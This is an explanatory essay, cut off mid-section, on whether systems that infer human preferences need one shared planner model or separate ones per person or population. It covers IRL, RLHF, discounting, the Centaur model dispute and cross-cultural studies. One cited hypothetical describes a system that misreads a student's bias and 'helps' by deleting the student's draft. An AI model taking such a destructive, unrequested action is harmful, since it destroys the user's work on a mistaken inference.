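# One planner model for all humans, or a separate model for each person or population

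## What a planner model is and what it would mean for everyone to share one

A planner model describes how people get from what they want to what they do, including the mistakes they make. AI researchers use planner models when they build systems that infer people's wants from their behaviour, such as which routes they drive, which posts they open, or which of two chatbot answers they pick. These systems can observe only the behaviour, so they need some account of how wants produce it to work out what people want. The standard methods apply one planner model to everybody. It is an open question whether that is good enough, or whether each country, age group or person needs a separate one.

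Inferring what people want is already practical on a large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that simply copying what people do falls short when the machine has to do better than the person, cope with new surroundings, or be open to inspection. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An accurate copy of this person would also smoke, and a model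 might predict every cigarette and still get wrong what the person values.

### Reward, policy and planner

Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, each receive a bonus. Ana saves hers and Ben spends his. An assistant that manages money for both of them tries to infer each person's goals from these choices.

A *reward function*, R, is a numerical description of what a person wants: how good each action is in each state. Here the state is "the bonus has arrived" and the actions are saving and spending. A *policy*, π, is what the person does, or how likely they are to do it, in each situation. The *planner*, p, is the function that turns the reward function into the policy:

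p(R) = π

All of a person's rationality, biases and errors sit in p. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the attempt to run this backwards: observe π, assume something about p, and solve for R. (In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is known and a machine learns to earn it.)

Many pairs of reward function and planning process generate the same behaviour. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that anyone who infers the reward from behaviour therefore needs an assumption about how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour alone removes the ambiguity.

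A wrong assumption about p can seriously distort the estimate of R. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. The student underestimated the work, and a system whose planner model includes this tendency can correct for it. If the system instead models the student as overvaluing short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then try to help by deleting the draft so that the student could write it again.

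### The usual assumption

Most IRL gets by with a simple planner. A *Boltzmann-rational* person picks better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times their value:

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b))

Here V(a) is the value of option a, including the future rewards it leads to, and the sum runs over all the available options b. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person picks the option they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they take the best option approaches 1. With two options worth 3 and 1 and β = 1, the person takes the better one with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. With β = 0.1, the probability is 0.55.

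*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a respectable argument for this formula. Suppose we know only that a person settles for good enough, and on average falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount. The paper proves that the Boltzmann rule is then the maximum-entropy description of their choices, meaning the one that adds no further assumption about how they choose. A larger shortfall means a lower β. Economists derived the same formula in a different way. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the "noise" need not be error, because the person may be choosing perfectly well and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the person sees.

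Developers also use the formula when they tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1 for every annotator.

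The rule cannot represent a mistake that leans in one direction. Evans and colleagues simulated a person choosing where to eat on three occasions, who ends up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A planner model with noise but no temptation implies that the person prefers donuts and went to the cafe by mistake. When Evans and colleagues allowed for people who give in to rewards that are close at hand, their model put a probability of 0.59 on the person preferring the cafe. That is not far above 0.5, and three meals can hardly support a stronger conclusion, but changing only the planner reversed which preference was more probable.

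### Two readings of Ben

The temptation in that model comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, a rule under which a reward R that arrives after a delay d counts, at the moment of choice, for

R / (1 + kd)

The number k sets how steeply the person discounts. The curve drops fast at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as time passes. Someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

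In an invented example, Ana gets a reward of 10 if she spends the bonus at once and 18 if she saves it, but the 18 comes a year later. Her k is 0.25 per year, so saving counts for 18/1.25 = 14.4. That is more than 10, so she saves, assuming β is high enough to ignore noise.

Ben's bank statement is consistent with at least two explanations of his spending. Spending the bonus may be worth more to him than to Ana, with a reward of 20, because it pays for a visit to his family abroad. In that case he plans just as Ana does, with k = 0.25, and spends because 20 is more than the discounted value of saving, 14.4. Or he may want exactly what Ana wants, with rewards of 10 for spending and 18 for saving, but be present-biased, with k = 1. The value of saving then falls to 18/2 = 9, which is less than the 10 he gets from spending.

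Suppose the assistant had asked Ben, a year before the bonus arrived, what he planned to do with it. The Ben who misses his family would compare 20/1.25 = 16 for spending with 18/1.5 = 12 for saving, and say he planned to spend it. The present-biased Ben would compare 10/2 = 5 for spending with 18/3 = 6 for saving, and sincerely say he planned to save it, but he would change his mind on payday.

An assistant should help the first Ben find a cheap flight, but it could offer the second an automatic transfer into savings well before payday. If it confuses the two, it locks up money that the first had good reason to spend and makes spending easier for the second, who gets a reward of 10 when he could have had 18. Calling the second Ben's steep discounting a mistake rather than one of his tastes is a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about what counts as a want or a mistake that we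 can't infer from behaviour alone.

### Three claims inside "one human planner"

The claim that all humans share a planner could mean that everyone's planner has the same form, that it also has the same parameters, or that each person uses the same planner across tasks. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal, and hyperbolic discounting shows how some of them can be true while others are false.

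The *form* of a planner is its equation or algorithm. Ana and the present-biased Ben share one, since both discount by 1/(1 + kd). But planners with the same discount curve can still use different algorithms. Evans and colleagues describe two simulated diners, Alice and Beth, who have similar preferences and both discount hyperbolically. Alice takes the shortest route to the vegetarian cafe, passes the donut shop and goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Alice is "naive" about her future self, while Beth is "sophisticated". Because this is a difference in algorithm, changing k cannot turn one into the other. The difference also matters for Ben, who has a reason to accept the automatic transfer only if he foresees his own weakness.

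Evans and colleagues deal with this by inferring the type of planner along with k and the noise. That is sensible, but a big enough equation, with a switch for every known way of planning, will fit everybody. The claim that everyone shares one form therefore has content only where the form rules something out. For example, if rewards are fixed and there is no noise, nobody who follows the hyperbolic curve plans to spend next year's bonus and then saves it when the day arrives.

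The *parameters* are the numbers in the equation, here k and β. Ana's k is 0.25 and Ben's is 1, which is enough to disprove the claim that everyone has the same parameters. Real people also differ in this way. Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer (2024) report in *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* that regular nicotine users discount money more steeply than non-users.

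The claim about tasks concerns one person at a time. If Ben has a k of 1 for money and 3 for pizza, then his planner has the same form for both but different numbers. Something like this seems to be common. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, researchers have found hyperbolic curves for money, food, drugs and sex, but people discount food more steeply than money. People who discount one good steeply also tend to discount others steeply, so knowing Ben's k for money helps somewhat in guessing his k for pizza.

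Other parameters generalize less well. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session and fitted a model to each task. All three models included a learning rate after good outcomes, which measures how far a single success shifts a person's expectations. Its average was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third, and a person's learning rate did not carry over between tasks. Decision noise, the counterpart of β, carried over in part. The tasks and their best-fitting models differed in design, which may explain some of the variation, but an assistant that watches people in real life will encounter situations that differ at least as much.

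The way a person plans may even change within a task. Kim and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated pedestrian across a road, and also used existing data from a simulated highway drive. Their model let the number of steps a person looks ahead depend on the current situation. Its top prediction matched the person's next action 64.7 per cent of the time on the crossing and 71.8 per cent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard model with unlimited foresight. Part of that gain may come from limiting foresight rather than from letting it vary. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments, but called even this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases for different tasks.

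A planner model's failure to carry over from one task to another is not by itself evidence against a model that everyone shares. If all humans had a k of 0.25 for money and 1 for food, nobody would use the same planner for both, but a single model that took the task as an input would fit everyone.

### Four ways to build the model

A designer who accepts some common form still has to decide whose parameters to estimate. There are four main options.

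| Option | What it holds fixed | What it estimates about planners |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Form and parameters, for every human | One set of parameters |
| Population-specific | Form for everyone; parameters within a group such as a country, age band or type of user | One set of parameters per group |
| Personalised | Usually the form; no parameters | One set of parameters per individual |
| Partially pooled | Form, and the general shape of the spread of parameters across people | The population's average and spread, and a set of parameters per individual that lies between that person's own data and the average |

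Current RLHF has examples of most of these. The standard method uses a universal planner. Liu and colleagues describe several proposals that give each annotator a separate β, which is a personalised planner with one parameter. They also describe a proposal that predicts β from an annotator's demographic and other background information, which is close to a population-specific planner. *PEBS* (2026) uses partial pooling. It deals with people who score chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but use the scale differently, so one rater's 70 may be another's 90. A model that ignores this fits an average rater who matches no actual person. *PEBS* instead estimates a correction for each rater and shrinks it towards the group's.

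### Different planners, different wants

Under all four options, including the universal planner, people can want different things, because R can vary from person to person. For example, the Ben who spends his bonus on a visit home has exactly the same planner as Ana.

The word "personalised" causes some confusion because much of the work it describes varies the wants and not the planner. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that gives each annotator a short list of weights on a common set of reward functions, so two people can score the same answer differently. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that does the reverse, inferring a separate discount rate for each person while everyone shares one reward function. Standard RLHF varies neither, so it can only treat disagreement between two annotators about the same pair of answers as noise.

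The choice of planner determines whether the assistant can explain a difference in behaviour only by different rewards or also by different planning. Suppose the assistant applies Ana's planner to everyone, with k fixed at 0.25, and takes the reward from saving to be 18. It must then conclude from Ben's spending that spending is worth more than 14.4 to him, which is wrong if he is impulsive. If k can vary by person, any reward for spending above 18/(1 + k) explains his choice, and Ana's own reward of 10 is enough once k exceeds 0.8. The personalised planner allows for both explanations, but Ben's choice about a single bonus is not enough to tell which is right.

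## The argument from shared cognitive architecture

The case for giving everyone the same planner starts from biology. Human hearts and livers work the same way everywhere, and the brain is an organ too. If the machinery that turns wants into actions is also the same in everyone, a designer who models it once has modelled it for the whole species. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Humans share a cognitive architecture, meaning the basic machinery of perception, memory, learning and choice, that is typical of the species.
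2. This architecture fixes how wants become actions.
3. The differences that remain between people are small, or they are differences in what people want and believe.
4. So one planner model is enough for everyone.

The claim that people share a cognitive architecture is the best-supported part of this argument. But the shared architecture seems to consist of mechanisms that build and adjust planners, and these can produce quite different planners in different people.

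### Why complex machinery is nearly universal

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, made the standard argument for a shared architecture in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). A complex adaptation such as the eye needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, because each child gets a random half of each parent's. If the genes for one part of the eye were rare, the shuffling would keep separating them from the genes for the other parts, and few people would have a working eye.

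Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, illustrates this with a calculation in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose an adaptation needs n genes, and a fraction f of the population carries each one, independently of the others. The fraction of people with all n genes is then fⁿ. If 10 per cent of people carry each of six genes, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) has all six, and natural selection cannot favour such a rare combination. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve gene by gene. One gene spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone carries it, a second gene that helps only alongside the first can spread too, and so on. By the time the adaptation has many parts, almost everyone has all of them.

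The argument allows for complex differences between men and women. Tooby and Cosmides say that nearly everyone carries the genes for both designs, and that a genetic switch selects one. The environment can also act as a switch. For example, everyone has the mechanism that thickens skin where something rubs it, but only some people have calluses. However, shuffling does not break up every set of genes. Male ruffs, which are wading birds, come in three types with different plumage and mating behaviour, and the genes responsible sit on a stretch of chromosome that shuffling leaves largely intact. The argument therefore creates a strong presumption that humans share their complex mental machinery, but does not quite prove it.

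The more serious problem for a universal planner is that the argument allows quantitative variation, as Tooby and Cosmides accept. All humans have the same skeleton but differ in height. Many genes each add or subtract a little, and legs work with almost any mixture of them, so reproduction can shuffle the genes without harm. The steepness of a person's discounting could easily vary in the same way. Ana and the present-biased Ben differ only in k, and a planner works with either value. Quantitative differences can still have large effects, since this one alone makes one of them save and the other spend. The evolutionary argument therefore supports at most a shared form, not shared parameters.

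### Biases as economies of thought

A shared architecture is of little use to a designer without an account of how it turns wants into actions. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer probably the most developed one in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). Their starting point is that thinking takes time and effort, and that a brain can run only some of the strategies a mathematician might think of. People who are *resource-rational* use the strategy with the best balance between the decisions it leads to and the thinking it requires:

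h* = the strategy h in H that maximizes (expected value of the outcome of using h in environment E) − (expected cost of running h)

H is the set of mental strategies available to the person. On this view, a bias is often just the error that remains when further thought is not worth the time and effort.

One example is *anchoring*, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just seen. Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the price of a flight after seeing an advertisement for $500. The right answer is $340, so they start $160 too high. Each round of thought halves the remaining error, so the first five rounds would remove $80, $40, $20, $10 and $5. Both value a dollar of accuracy at a dollar. A round of thought costs Ana the equivalent of $6, so she stops after four rounds and says $350. Ben is looking after two small children, and a round costs him the equivalent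 of $30, so he stops after two and says $380.

Ben's answer is less accurate than Ana's, but he follows the same rule. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). They varied the penalties for taking time and for being wrong. Participants anchored more when the time penalty was high and less when the error penalty was high.

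This helps the argument for a universal planner in one respect. If a single principle generates many biases, a designer does not have to list them all, and has some reason to expect the same ones in most people. But the principle also predicts different behaviour wherever costs, abilities or environments differ. The planner is no longer a function of the reward alone. Instead of p(R) = π, the designer has

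p(R, H, c, E) = π

where c is the cost of thinking. This p may well be universal, but an assistant can use it only if it knows the other inputs for the person in front of it. Suppose the assistant assumes that a round of thought costs Ben $6, as it does Ana. It sees that he declined a third round, which would have removed $20 of error. It must then infer that a dollar of accuracy is worth less than 30 cents to him (6/20). Ben cares about money as much as Ana does, and the assistant has mistaken a busy evening for indifference.

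Resource rationality can also make nearly any behaviour look optimal if someone chooses the penalties for thinking and error, and the list of strategies, after seeing the behaviour. The anchoring experiment is convincing because the researchers set the penalties beforehand, which nobody has done for everyday data. It is also unclear how anyone finds the best strategy, since searching for it could take more thought than the original problem. The natural answer, which Lieder and Griffiths give, is that evolution and learning do most of the search in advance. If so, a person's planner depends partly on what they have had the chance to learn.

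### Strategies that people learn

Learned strategies are hard to reconcile with the claim that people differ only slightly, or only in wants and beliefs. For example, Ana and Ben are each deciding whether to save $1,000 for thirty years at 7 per cent annual interest. Ana knows how to compound interest and calculates that she would end up with $7,612. Ben adds $70 thirty times and gets $3,100. He might then turn down an offer that Ana accepts, although they want the same things and discount the future equally.

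Statistical training has similar effects. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found that graduate students in psychology and medicine became considerably better at applying statistical ideas to everyday problems during their training, while chemistry students did not improve. Two people who entered university with similar habits of reasoning could therefore leave with different ones.

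People can even learn to manage their own planners. One way is to use a *commitment device*, an arrangement by which someone restricts their own future choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28 per cent accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. A present-biased Ben who learns to open such an account still discounts just as steeply, but he has moved from the "naive" algorithm to the "sophisticated" one.

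A defender of the universal planner could reply that these are all differences in belief. Ben has a false belief about his balance in thirty years, and the person who opens a locked account has a true belief about payday. This reply works for the thirty-year sum, since Evans and colleagues' models already allow for false beliefs. It works less well for statistical reasoning, a procedure that people apply to some problems and forget to apply to others. And if every learned procedure counts as a belief, all that remains of the planner is a general learning mechanism whose input is everything that has ever happened to the person. Such a mechanism may be universal, but an assistant with a few months of bank statements cannot run it and needs the planner that Ben has now.

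### One model trained on sixty thousand people

A planner with fixed parameters cannot handle learned strategies, but a more flexible model might. One test is to train a single model on data from a large number of people and see how well it predicts the behavior of others. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

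Binz and colleagues assembled a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include gambling games and tasks involving memory, category learning and planning over several steps. The team transcribed each participant's whole session into ordinary English, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small add-on with 0.15 per cent as many parameters.

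To test Centaur, they trained it on data from 90 per cent of the participants and used it to predict the responses of the other 10 per cent. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. They compared it with Llama without the extra training and with specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods averaged over responses, so lower is better. In the first row, they correspond to a geometric mean probability for the person's actual response of 64 per cent under Centaur, 56 per cent under Llama and 57 per cent under the specialised models.

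| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar planning task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling game with three options, where the most similar training experiment had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

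On new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. This is the best evidence so far that one model could be enough, since a single set of weights can evidently predict many people's behaviour on many tasks.

Centaur's result is weaker evidence for a universal planner, though, because of how the models were compared. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that using shared parameters puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. In effect, the specialised models were universal planners, while Centaur received the participant's earlier choices as input for every prediction.

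The specialised model's score of 0.98 in the three-option game needs similar caution. Random guessing among three options would score 1.10, so the model, whose parameters came from the two-option game, did little better than chance. The result is stronger evidence that parameters fitted on one task can transfer badly to a closely related one than that Centaur captures human nature. Such poor transfer is consistent with Eckstein and colleagues' finding about learning rates.

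### Personalisation inside a single model

A model that reads a person's history can adapt to that person without any change to its weights. The bonus example shows how. Suppose half of all people have a k of 0.25 and half have a k of 1, everyone gets 10 from spending and 18 from saving a year later, and β is 1. A person with the lower k saves with probability 0.99, and a person with the higher k saves with probability 0.27. The best prediction for someone's next choice averages over the two types, weighted by how probable each one is given the choices so far:

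P(next choice | history) = Σ P(next choice | k) × P(k | history)

For a stranger, this formula gives a 63 per cent chance of saving. If the person has saved once before, it gives 83 per cent, and if they have spent once, 28 per cent. The formula is the same for everyone, but it makes different predictions for people with different histories, much as partial pooling does.

Nobody has shown that Centaur carries out this sum, but its training favours anything that approximates it, because the sum gives better predictions than treating everyone alike. One of Binz and colleagues' results also suggests that Centaur does something similar. In the "two-step task", some people repeat first moves that recently led to a reward, while others work out which first move is likely to lead to the better second stage. When Centaur played the game by itself, with its own choices fed back to it, some runs looked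 like the first kind of player, some like the second and some like a mixture. The distribution resembled the human one. Binz and colleagues conclude that the model captures the whole population rather than the average participant. If so, one model has learned several ways of planning, and the result doesn't show that everyone plans in the same way.

The history is also almost the only information Centaur can use to adapt to a person. Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 neglects information about individual differences, and they want future prompts to include age, personality and socioeconomic status. They also acknowledge that most participants come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. A high average score on new participants from this pool is weak evidence of how well the model would predict people outside it, and direct comparisons between countries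 have given mixed results.

Researchers dispute how much of Centaur's accuracy depends on a person's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and removed parts of the prompt. In one version they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an instruction to choose the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When only the sequence of past choices remained, with no description of the task, Centaur still outperformed those models on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that the model relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat a response or alternate. However, Centaur did best with the full prompt, so it was using the rest of the information as well.

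Oh and Gobet repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), with eight smaller models trained on Psych-101 and 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over random guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than random guessing, and with only the choice history left they did worse still. Liu and Ding's finding about instructions therefore holds up, but past choices alone are usually not enough.

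These experiments do not quite settle how much the models personalise. Measuring that would require removing the earlier choices while leaving everything else in place, and none of Oh and Gobet's conditions does this. A model trained on full prompts may also fail on stripped ones because it has never seen anything like them. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, come closer to this measurement. They tested Centaur on nine studies in which programmers read code, for instance to say what it would output, and varied whether the model saw earlier trials and responses. Centaur matched the spread of human answers better than Llama did and depended less on the earlier responses. So some of what it learned from psychology experiments seems to apply to people in general, even in a field far from its training. But matching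 the spread of answers in a group is an easier test than predicting what each member will do.

### Accurate predictions, strange behaviour

A model can predict people well and still behave quite unlike them. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two options pay out 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and the odds swap halfway through without warning. A model that usually predicts that the player will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, because players mostly repeat themselves. When the same model plays the game itself, it keeps choosing the option that was better at first long after it has become the worse one.

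Centaur has a version of this problem. Namazova and colleagues found that it predicted a simulated learner's choices in this game better than Llama did. But when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Centaur was not trained on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people have to work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes, and it made far more errors on that test than humans do.

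Findings conflict directly on a third game, the "horizon task", in which people explore more when they have many turns left to use what they find out. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it missed both the effect of having more turns and the way people's choices improve as the game goes on. The two teams summarised the behaviour differently, and a player can earn an average score close to people's while making its good choices at the wrong times. That may explain some of the conflict, but probably not all.

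Bowers and colleagues (2025) make the broadest attack in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They praise Psych-101 as a resource but object that Binz and colleagues never put Centaur through severe tests, meaning tests of the specific effects that psychologists use to tell theories apart. They add that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in wildly implausible ways. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the team found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from those of humans. O'Grady (2025), reporting on the dispute for *Science*, mentions that Centaur could recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed.

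The objection about limits matters most for the argument from shared architecture. Limited memory is one of the clearest things humans have in common, and on Lieder and Griffiths's account it helps determine which strategies a person can use. A model that remembers everything has a different set of strategies available. It may have learned to reproduce what people do in familiar experiments without having the memory limit that explains why they do it. If so, there is no reason to trust its predictions where that limit causes a new kind of mistake.

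Binz and colleagues do not seem to have answered Liu and Ding's results in detail. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not responded to questions about the results by the time of publication. In the same article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, says that a test on four tasks does not refute the broader programme but does shift the burden of proof. That seems fair, though Oh and Gobet's results have since shifted some of that burden back.

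### Smaller models and new tasks

Oh and Gobet also tested how large such a model has to be. They trained fourteen models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on the same data. For new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if its trainable add-on was large enough. Data from more people did not help much either. Four successive doublings of the data, from a sixteenth of Psych-101 to all of it, improved their largest model's score by 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

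The diminishing returns from adding people fit both a universal planner and a well-learned population of different planners. A supporter of the universal planner could argue that if sixty thousand people had sixty thousand different planners, the returns would probably fall more slowly. But once a model has learned the range of ways in which people play a particular game, it can place a new player within that range from the player's first few choices, so adding more players helps little.

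The models did much worse on eighteen experiments that were not in the training data. Eight comparable models scored between 0.788 and 1.033 on these, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 on familiar experiments. Larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen beat a 14-billion-parameter model never trained on psychological data. Much of what the smaller models learned from Psych-101 was specific to those 160 experiments. This should worry anyone who hopes to train a planner in the laboratory and use it in an assistant, because managing money or choosing a flight differs from a gambling game far more than one gambling game differs from another.

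Psych-101 also cannot show whether a person plans the same way across tasks. Oh and Gobet note that each participant belongs to a single experiment, both in Psych-101 and in its successor Psych-201, which is 3.5 times as large. A model trained on such data can learn that people who gamble recklessly on one turn will probably do so on the next, but not how the same people plan in a different task, such as saving for a holiday.

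### Why a predictor of choices is not a planner

Even if a future version of Centaur perfectly predicted everyone on every task, it would supply only the policy π. To infer what people value, an assistant needs the planner p, which describes how behaviour would change if the reward changed. Centaur has no separate input for the reward, only a text that mixes the goal, the situation and the person's habits.

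Centaur differed from a planner when Liu and Ding put an instruction to choose J every time in the prompt. A planner given a new goal should produce new behaviour, but Centaur kept predicting the participants' original choices fairly well. This was a sensible prediction, since the transcript contained a long record of someone who was plainly not choosing J every time. But it means a designer cannot simply write a different goal into the prompt and read off what a person with that goal would do.

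The training data make this worse. In many of these experiments, the researchers told participants what to aim for, usually points, so the reward was more or less known and people differed mainly in how they pursued it. With Ben's bonus, the assistant is trying to find out what the reward is, and even a perfect prediction that he will spend the money can't show which of the two readings of him is right.

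Oh and Gobet suggest a more modest use for these models, which is to estimate how much of people's behaviour in a given experiment is predictable at all. The models can do this without specifying a mechanism. If a simple theory predicts much less than that, the behaviour in that experiment contains a pattern the theory doesn't capture, and researchers can look for it there.

Binz and colleagues give an example of how this can lead back to something like a planner. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as an equation, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, against 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then found that in all the choices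 that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that weighs the number of good ratings together with the experts' reliability, instead of using reliability only to break ties, scored 71.7.

That equation is a Boltzmann-type rule of the kind used in IRL, and anyone can read what it implies about how people weigh evidence. It assumes that participants wanted the better product. Binz and colleagues got its score of 71.7 by using the same form for everyone and fitting the parameters to each participant separately.

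## What differs and what does not between countries

Most of the data behind planner models come from a narrow group of people. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, named this group WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cite an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, in which 96 per cent of participants came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12 per cent of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. Centaur's training data also come disproportionately from WEIRD participants.

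Henrich and colleagues reviewed areas in which researchers had mostly assumed that everyone is alike, such as visual perception, fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning. They found substantial variation between populations, with WEIRD people often at the extreme end, so samples of Western students can be a poor guide to people elsewhere. They still expected humans to have many psychological similarities, but complained that nobody could tell which features are common to everyone while nearly all the data came from one kind of person.

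This could be a problem for a universal planner in either of two ways. Researchers using Western data might have chosen the wrong form of equation, so a designer would need a different one elsewhere. Or the form might be right and only the parameter values wrong, in which case changing them would be enough.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The best-known example in this debate is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with ordinary arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equal line whose fins splay outwards. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and his colleagues showed the figure to people in more than a dozen societies. American students in Illinois experienced a strong illusion, while the San of southern Africa hardly seemed to see it at all. Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among right-angled walls learn to read the fins as the corners of rooms and buildings. If culture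 affects even basic perception, a designer has little reason to expect planners to be unaffected by it.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the carpentry theory of the Müller-Lyer illusion is almost certainly false. Animals from very different habitats are subject to the illusion. It works with curves instead of straight fins, and it occurs in senses other than vision. People born blind experience it once surgeons restore their sight, although they had never seen a corner before. The early cross-cultural data also conflict. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungles of southern India, experienced a stronger illusion than English participants did, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

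Most of this evidence concerns where the illusion comes from. It shows that people can have it without any carpentry around them, but its strength might still vary between people. Amir and Firestone consider the evidence for such differences inconsistent and partly a product of questionable research practices. The wider debate continues, since people in rural Namibia seem to see several other illusions quite differently from people in British and American cities. In any case, the illusion changes what a person believes about two lines and is little evidence of how they would choose between them.

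### A learned mistake in eleven countries

*Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test, which looked for a mistake in choice itself among 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (2023).

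Participants saw pairs of abstract icons and had to learn by trial and error which icon in each pair paid more. They earned money for their points, but nobody told them the odds. After every choice they saw what both icons had paid. There were eight icons, two of each of these types:

| Icon | What it pays | Average value | Its partner while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points, 75% of the time | 7.5 | B |
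| B | 10 points, 25% of the time | 2.5 | A |
| C | 1 point, 75% of the time | 0.75 | D |
| D | 1 point, 25% of the time | 0.25 | C |

People picked the better icon about 80 per cent of the time in both kinds of pair, even though the A–B pairs involved ten times as many points. The researchers then rearranged the icons into new pairs and stopped showing the results. When B appeared with C, participants should have chosen B, which gives more than three times as many points on average. They chose B only 33 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The average was below 50 per cent in every country.

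Participants seem to have remembered how well each icon did compared with its partner, but not how much it was worth. C had been the better icon in its pair, and B the worse icon in its own. This explanation also fits the choice between A and C. Both had been the better icon in their pairs, and people chose A only 56 per cent of the time although it was worth ten times as much on average.

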